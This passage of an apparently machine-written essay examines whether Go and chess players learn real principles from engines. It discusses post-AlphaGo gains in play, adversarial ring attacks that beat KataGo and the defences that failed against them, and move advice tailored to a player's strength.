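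Shin, Kim and Kim conclude from the delay that people learn from an AI system when they can follow its reasoning. They use "reasoning" to mean the evaluations and expected continuations that Leela Zero showed alongside its moves, whereas AlphaGo had shown players only its moves. But it matters at least as much that players could use Leela Zero to analyse any position as often as they liked, while AlphaGo had left them a limited number of games. This unlimited access would also help players who wanted to memorise moves.

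Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, treat one comparison in the Korean data as a natural experiment. Professionals who were doing military service when the engines came out, and had no access to them, didn't improve. This is good evidence that the rise didn't happen to everyone. But soldiers also have less time to train and fewer strong opponents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the engines from the other effects of being a full-time player.

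In two further checks, Choi and colleagues found that players improved more in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was intense, than in Japan. They also found that the quality of play did not rise after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so practising against just any computer was not enough.

Each of these comparisons has its own weakness, but they would all have to mislead in the same direction for engines to be irrelevant. They support the claim that access to a strong engine improved play, but they are much weaker evidence about what the players learned from it.

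### Chess and shogi

Chess has no equally clear dividing line. Professionals had been training with strong engines for years when DeepMind published AlphaZero's games, and DeepMind never released the program. Beheim, citing Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, reports that chess skill rose noticeably after Deep Blue's victory, especially among young players in the early 2000s. Since then players have improved steadily, with no clear jump after AlphaZero.

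Grandmasters may have adopted AlphaZero's ideas, such as the h-pawn advance that Carlsen and Shankland used, even if the average held steady. An engine could sort positions by whether the advance works, and researchers could then compare how often grandmasters played it in each group before and after 2017. If players learned when to advance the pawn, the move should have become more common only where it works, whereas copying the look of AlphaZero's play should have made it more common in both groups.

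Early chess computers show why improvement alone is not enough to conclude that players learned new principles from a machine. Choi and colleagues discuss a study of 20,000 players by Gaessler and Piezunka, which compared Western Europeans, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who could buy them only from 1989. Access helped players who were weaker than the machines, apparently by giving them an opponent to practise against. The machines were weaker than the best players and had no superhuman ideas for anyone to learn.

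*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* finds that in shogi, AI narrowed the performance gap between professionals of the same age who differed in natural ability. That would make sense if studying with an engine can partly make up for less natural ability. But the study measures who wins, and one player's win is another's loss, so it can't show whether anyone's moves got better.

### More tension on the board

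If players did learn something general from engines, it should be visible beyond the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for such learning using a measure they call strategic tension, which is high when the fates of many groups and disputed areas depend on one another. For example, if two weak black groups lie on either side of a disputed area, a white stone between them may threaten both, and Black may be able to save only one. Two living groups in opposite corners add little tension because they have almost no effect on each other.

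To calculate tension, Cerioli and colleagues have KataGo forecast who will own each point of the board. They add a stone at random, see which groups and disputed areas change together, and repeat this several times. They then link the groups and areas that change together, giving stronger links to those closer to each other. Tension is a single number calculated from these links, and it is higher when many strong links connect. The researchers calculated it for the first 200 moves of top professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period.

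Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked from 2016 to 2019. It has since settled above its pre-AlphaGo level and slightly below the level in Leela Zero's games.

The early start is a problem for the claim in the title. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, including Crazy Stone. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement even after the 2015 version. The sample combines Japanese title matches with international tournaments, so a shift in who was playing might explain the early rise. Beheim also describes how the internet joined many small communities of players into a few very large ones, which could have contributed. Engines may have sped up a trend that began without them.

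Simple habits don't point to imitation either. Cerioli and colleagues compared professionals with programs from computer Go tournaments. The programs play farther from the previous move, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Since 2016, professionals have shifted slightly away from the programs' habits on all three measures. This is weaker evidence against learning from engines than it seems, because the tournament programs are poor models. They vary widely in strength, and their games ended with an average lead of 109 points, compared with 19 in human games. Leela Zero, which professionals did study, already had habits close to theirs, so they had little to imitate on these measures.

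Higher tension doesn't by itself mean better play. Beginners' games have more of it than games of random moves, because beginners crowd their stones together and fight over all of them. The results also don't show that professionals have learned to handle tension, although the title suggests they have. In games that were still close, professionals after 2016 made almost no serious errors in the first 40 moves, but about 5 to 10% of their moves between moves 80 and 150 were serious errors, rising to nearly 15% towards move 190. The researchers give no such figures for earlier professionals, who may have made more or fewer errors.

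Still, nobody can memorise how to keep a game unsettled for 200 moves. If professionals now leave more of the board undecided, they may have learned a principle such as "don't settle a position before you have to". But the new corner patterns may simply leave more of the board unsettled, without any change in how players think.

Existing records could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could select games played since 2017 in which all four corners follow patterns that were common before AlphaGo, and compare the later moves with those in older games that began the same way. Better moves and higher tension in the recent games would mean that players had learned something that carries over to positions the engines didn't prepare them for. If both differences disappeared, the new patterns would be the more likely source. Players who still choose old patterns may use engines less,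 so the comparison should use games by the same players from before and after 2017.

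## When does a principle taken from a superhuman system fail?

Go players study with engines because engines evaluate almost every position better than people do, but a principle drawn from an engine can still fail. The engine may not use the general rule that its moves seem to follow, in which case its moves depart from the rule in unusual positions. Or the rule may work for the engine but not for a person who can't find the necessary follow-up moves.

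### Rings in Go

Two empty points, called eyes, keep a living group safe. A group without two eyes has to connect to a safe group or win a capturing race, in which each player tries to fill the liberties of the other's group first. Players learn early to count liberties in these races.

Suppose Black has a small living group inside White's territory, and White's stones form a closed ring around it. Black then surrounds the ring from outside. White can't capture the inner group, because it has two eyes. If the ring has no eyes and can't break out, Black can fill its liberties one by one and capture it. Amateurs can see this coming by counting liberties, but KataGo, playing White, tends to make small moves elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring.

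Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, discovered this weakness by training an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played every game against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass and trained a new adversary, which won by capturing rings. Training this second adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

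The table shows how often the adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of the time without the restriction on passing. A visit is one round of search, and the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it.

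KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring. This may explain why extra search helps so little. The search averages the network's evaluations of later positions, and most of these are wrong in the same way as long as the positions still contain the ring.

Without further training, the adversary also beat the engines Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of the engine it was playing. A person can adapt the method better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked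 player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap. He also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won that game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

### What KataGo may be counting

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network was then built mainly from convolutions, in which each point of the board receives information only from its neighbours at each step. Such a network could count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone along the group. In a row of three stones with one, two and one liberties, the total at the middle stone is its own 2 plus 1 from each side, which gives the correct count of 4.

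In a ring of stones, a running total of liberties can come back to where it started and count the same liberties again. If the ring has six liberties, the total is 6 after one lap and 12 after two, so a doomed ring looks safe. To avoid this, the network would need a more complicated calculation that keeps track of which liberties it had already counted.

When Wu edited many of the misjudged positions to break the ring but keep the group inside surrounded, the misjudgement went away. The essay's author doubts that double counting fully explains the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu answers that his explanation predicts this, since those problems contain no large ring. He was more than 70% confident that convolutions and a shortage of examples were the main cause, even if the details were wrong.

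Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activations were similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The comparison shows where the network starts to treat closed and open rings differently, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. Copying those channels from one position to the other, as Haoxing Du did for ladders, would test whether they cause the misjudgement.

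### Defences that did not hold

From December 2022, KataGo's training started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new network that used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different attack on the ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was longer training on ring positions, which later KataGo networks had received. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a network trained by self-play that replaced the convolutions with a transformer, which can pass information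 between distant points in a single layer.

| Defended system | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, with many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% |
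| Transformer | Ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but a new variation of the ring could beat it. People find these variations subtle and about equally easy to handle.

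The transformer also lost, so convolutions are not the only cause of the vulnerability. It lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The network in *ResTNet* (2024) mixes convolutions with transformer layers and cuts the attack's average success rate well below the earlier 70.44%, but Tseng and colleagues note that such a hybrid remains vulnerable.

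In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), Wu says that handmade examples have corrected the vast majority of the ring positions KataGo used to misjudge, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. The correct evaluation can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large the eyes are, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once, and nobody can supply examples of every combination.

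KataGo's self-play has since moved to transformers, which play better with the same amount of computing. The announcements on KataGo's training site don't mention rings, and the experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect the switch alone to help with them. In August 2026 the Chinese professional Ke Jie, who had lost all three of his games against AlphaGo, said that people can now beat top programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark without games to support it, but the remark fits what Pelrine had done.

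### Do networks arrive at human concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some concepts summarize the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo's weakness as evidence against this hypothesis. Go has few concepts, and liberties and living groups are among the most basic. Its author had been certain that strong engines would learn them robustly. KataGo instead learned something that agrees with these concepts in ordinary play but fails on large rings of stones.

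Wu replies that KataGo's training did almost nothing to favour the correct concept. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A group's liberties can be treated as the set of all empty points next to it, or as a running total passed from stone to stone. The running total is easier to compute, though harder to define, and gives the same answer as the set in nearly every game. KataGo's evaluations of many rings changed dramatically within two months after ring positions were added to a few tenths of a percent of training games.

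Rarity explains well why the original KataGo had the weakness. It doesn't explain the nine-round arms race, where KataGo faced a ring-building adversary in 18% of its games and still lost to a new kind of ring. The problem there was the variety of rings, which Wu stressed in 2026. He says rings can fool people at first too, but a person can grasp the idea from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every combination. A network with the general concept of liberties should handle a new ring as well as it handled the previous one.

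Another reader of the essay sees the attack as evidence for shared concepts. The adversary won with a plan that people can describe in terms of living groups and capturing races and can carry out themselves, although it could have won with moves that nobody understood. This is a fair point, but it concerns the adversary's plan, not KataGo's knowledge. The hypothesis holds up best in a weaker form, in which networks and people arrive at concepts that agree on common positions. The chess transformer that played much worse from shuffled starting positions also fits this form.

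### What ordinary games leave out

Someone who watches KataGo's ordinary games could conclude that it protects groups that run short of liberties, and this conclusion would pass most tests. If dangerous rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, a test on 1,000 ordinary games has at least a 37% chance of containing none. A test on 100,000 games would contain up to about 100, but leaving them out would change the average score by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

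The rule "count the liberties" is valid, but KataGo breaks it. A player who used KataGo to check the rule on a ring-shaped group would therefore see a correct rule rejected with 99% confidence. Backgammon players met a milder version of this problem when they copied TD-Gammon's exaggerated preference for splitting. Evidence from ordinary games supports a principle only for the kinds of position those games contain.

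### When the engine's best move is bad advice

A principle can also fail when the engine's recommended move is right, because the engine's evaluation assumes strong play afterward. For example, a club player who copied AlphaZero's queen sacrifice would probably lose.

As an invented example, suppose a sharp move wins if the player finds the right move on each of the next three turns and loses otherwise, while a quiet move wins 70% of the time for any player. A player who finds each right move with probability q wins q³ of the games after the sharp move.

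| Chance of finding each move | Wins after the sharp move | Wins after the quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 70% |
| 80% | 51% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

An engine that finds every move should play the sharp one. A person should do so only if q is above about 89%.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, apply this idea to chess. Let V(s) be the expected result when a player of a certain rating plays on from position s, and Q(s, a) the expected result when that player first makes move a and then plays on as usual. An adviser who may step in only once should recommend the move with the largest

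gain = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The researchers call this strategy Valuemax. To estimate Q and V, they further trained an Lc0 network on 256 million positions from online games. They included the players' ratings in the input, so the network predicts the moves and results typical of each rating level.

In 500,000 positions, the network played each game out 64 times at the player's rating to compare the player's own move, Stockfish's choice and the Valuemax move. The Valuemax move won over 2 percentage points more often than Stockfish's choice for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points more often for those rated 2400. Stronger players are better at following up the engine's moves, so they lose less by playing them.

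The result changes when the adviser can step in often. For players rated 800, Valuemax gave better results than Stockfish as long as the adviser chose no more than about half of the moves. For players rated 2400, the limit was about 5%. Beyond these limits, Stockfish's choices were better because the adviser increasingly supplied the follow-up moves too. A principle is more like an adviser who steps in occasionally, since it suggests a move and leaves the player to find the follow-up.

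The researchers selected 100 positions in which they expected Valuemax's move to gain at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and a typical human move. Twenty people then played 30 games each. Each game started just after one of these three moves, and the participant played on against the humanlike network. Participants had three minutes per game, plus two seconds per move.

Below a rating of 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), by more than 35 points at the lowest level. The strongest players did equally well with Valuemax and Stockfish, despite the predicted gap of 20 points. The way the researchers chose the positions is one likely reason. Real gaps of 20 points must be rare among strong players, whose average gap is 0.3, so more of the gaps the network predicted for them may have been errors.

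The trial shows that an engine's best move can be bad advice for a club player, but not how often, because the positions were far from typical. The participants started playing after the move, so they never had to understand or accept the advice. Nobody tested whether they would play better later, and a difficult move might teach a student something useful even if it loses them the game.

The network played both sides at the same level in the simulations, so a move can score well because weak opponents answer it badly. A player who learned to rely on such moves would do worse against better opponents. Repeating the trial with stronger opponents would distinguish moves that are easy to follow up from moves that set traps.

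Narayanan and colleagues also compared the positions where Valuemax helps most with Stockfish's handwritten concepts. A weak enemy king correlated strongly with interventions for weaker players but not for stronger ones, perhaps because weaker players need help to finish an attack. This preliminary result suggests that a principle about exposed kings could be useful to weaker players but redundant for stronger ones.

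### Checking a principle before relying on it

Checking a principle with several separately developed engines helps, but even these can share a mistake. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudge rings of stones. The adversary project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists three more engines that are vulnerable to the attack. An exact solution is a better check where one exists. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares the engine's moves in Go endgame puzzles with those of a program that solves each puzzle perfectly. Chess tablebases could provide the same check for claims about endings, such as that a white pawn on h6 makes Black's pawn on h7 a lasting weakness.

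The reason behind a principle needs its own test. Wu's edited boards are a good model, because he opened the ring but kept the group inside surrounded. To test the reason for the advance to h6, one could move Black's bishop off g7 or change which squares are open to the king, then check whether the engine still chooses the advance. If it does, even with the supposed reason removed, that reason is probably wrong or incomplete.

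Random test positions are likely to miss rare exceptions, so researchers should also search for them deliberately. They could build a player that follows the principle whenever it applies, then train an opponent against it, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. If the opponent beats this player much more often than it beats the same engine without the principle, its games will show where the principle fails. Training an opponent takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that avoids this by searching directly for situations in which a trained program fails. Finding no exceptions is weaker evidence than finding one, since enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its weakness with rings of stones.

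A trial with people should use players of the strength the principle is meant for, because success with players rated 2200 would not show whether players rated 1200 should follow it. The trial would need about 100 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between win rates near 50%, and about 10,000 to detect a 2-point difference. It therefore makes sense to start with positions where the principle should matter most, and to add a random sample to see whether it also helps in ordinary ones. The participants should study the principle and then choose their own moves, because a true rule can make people play worse, as one did in the Island Game.
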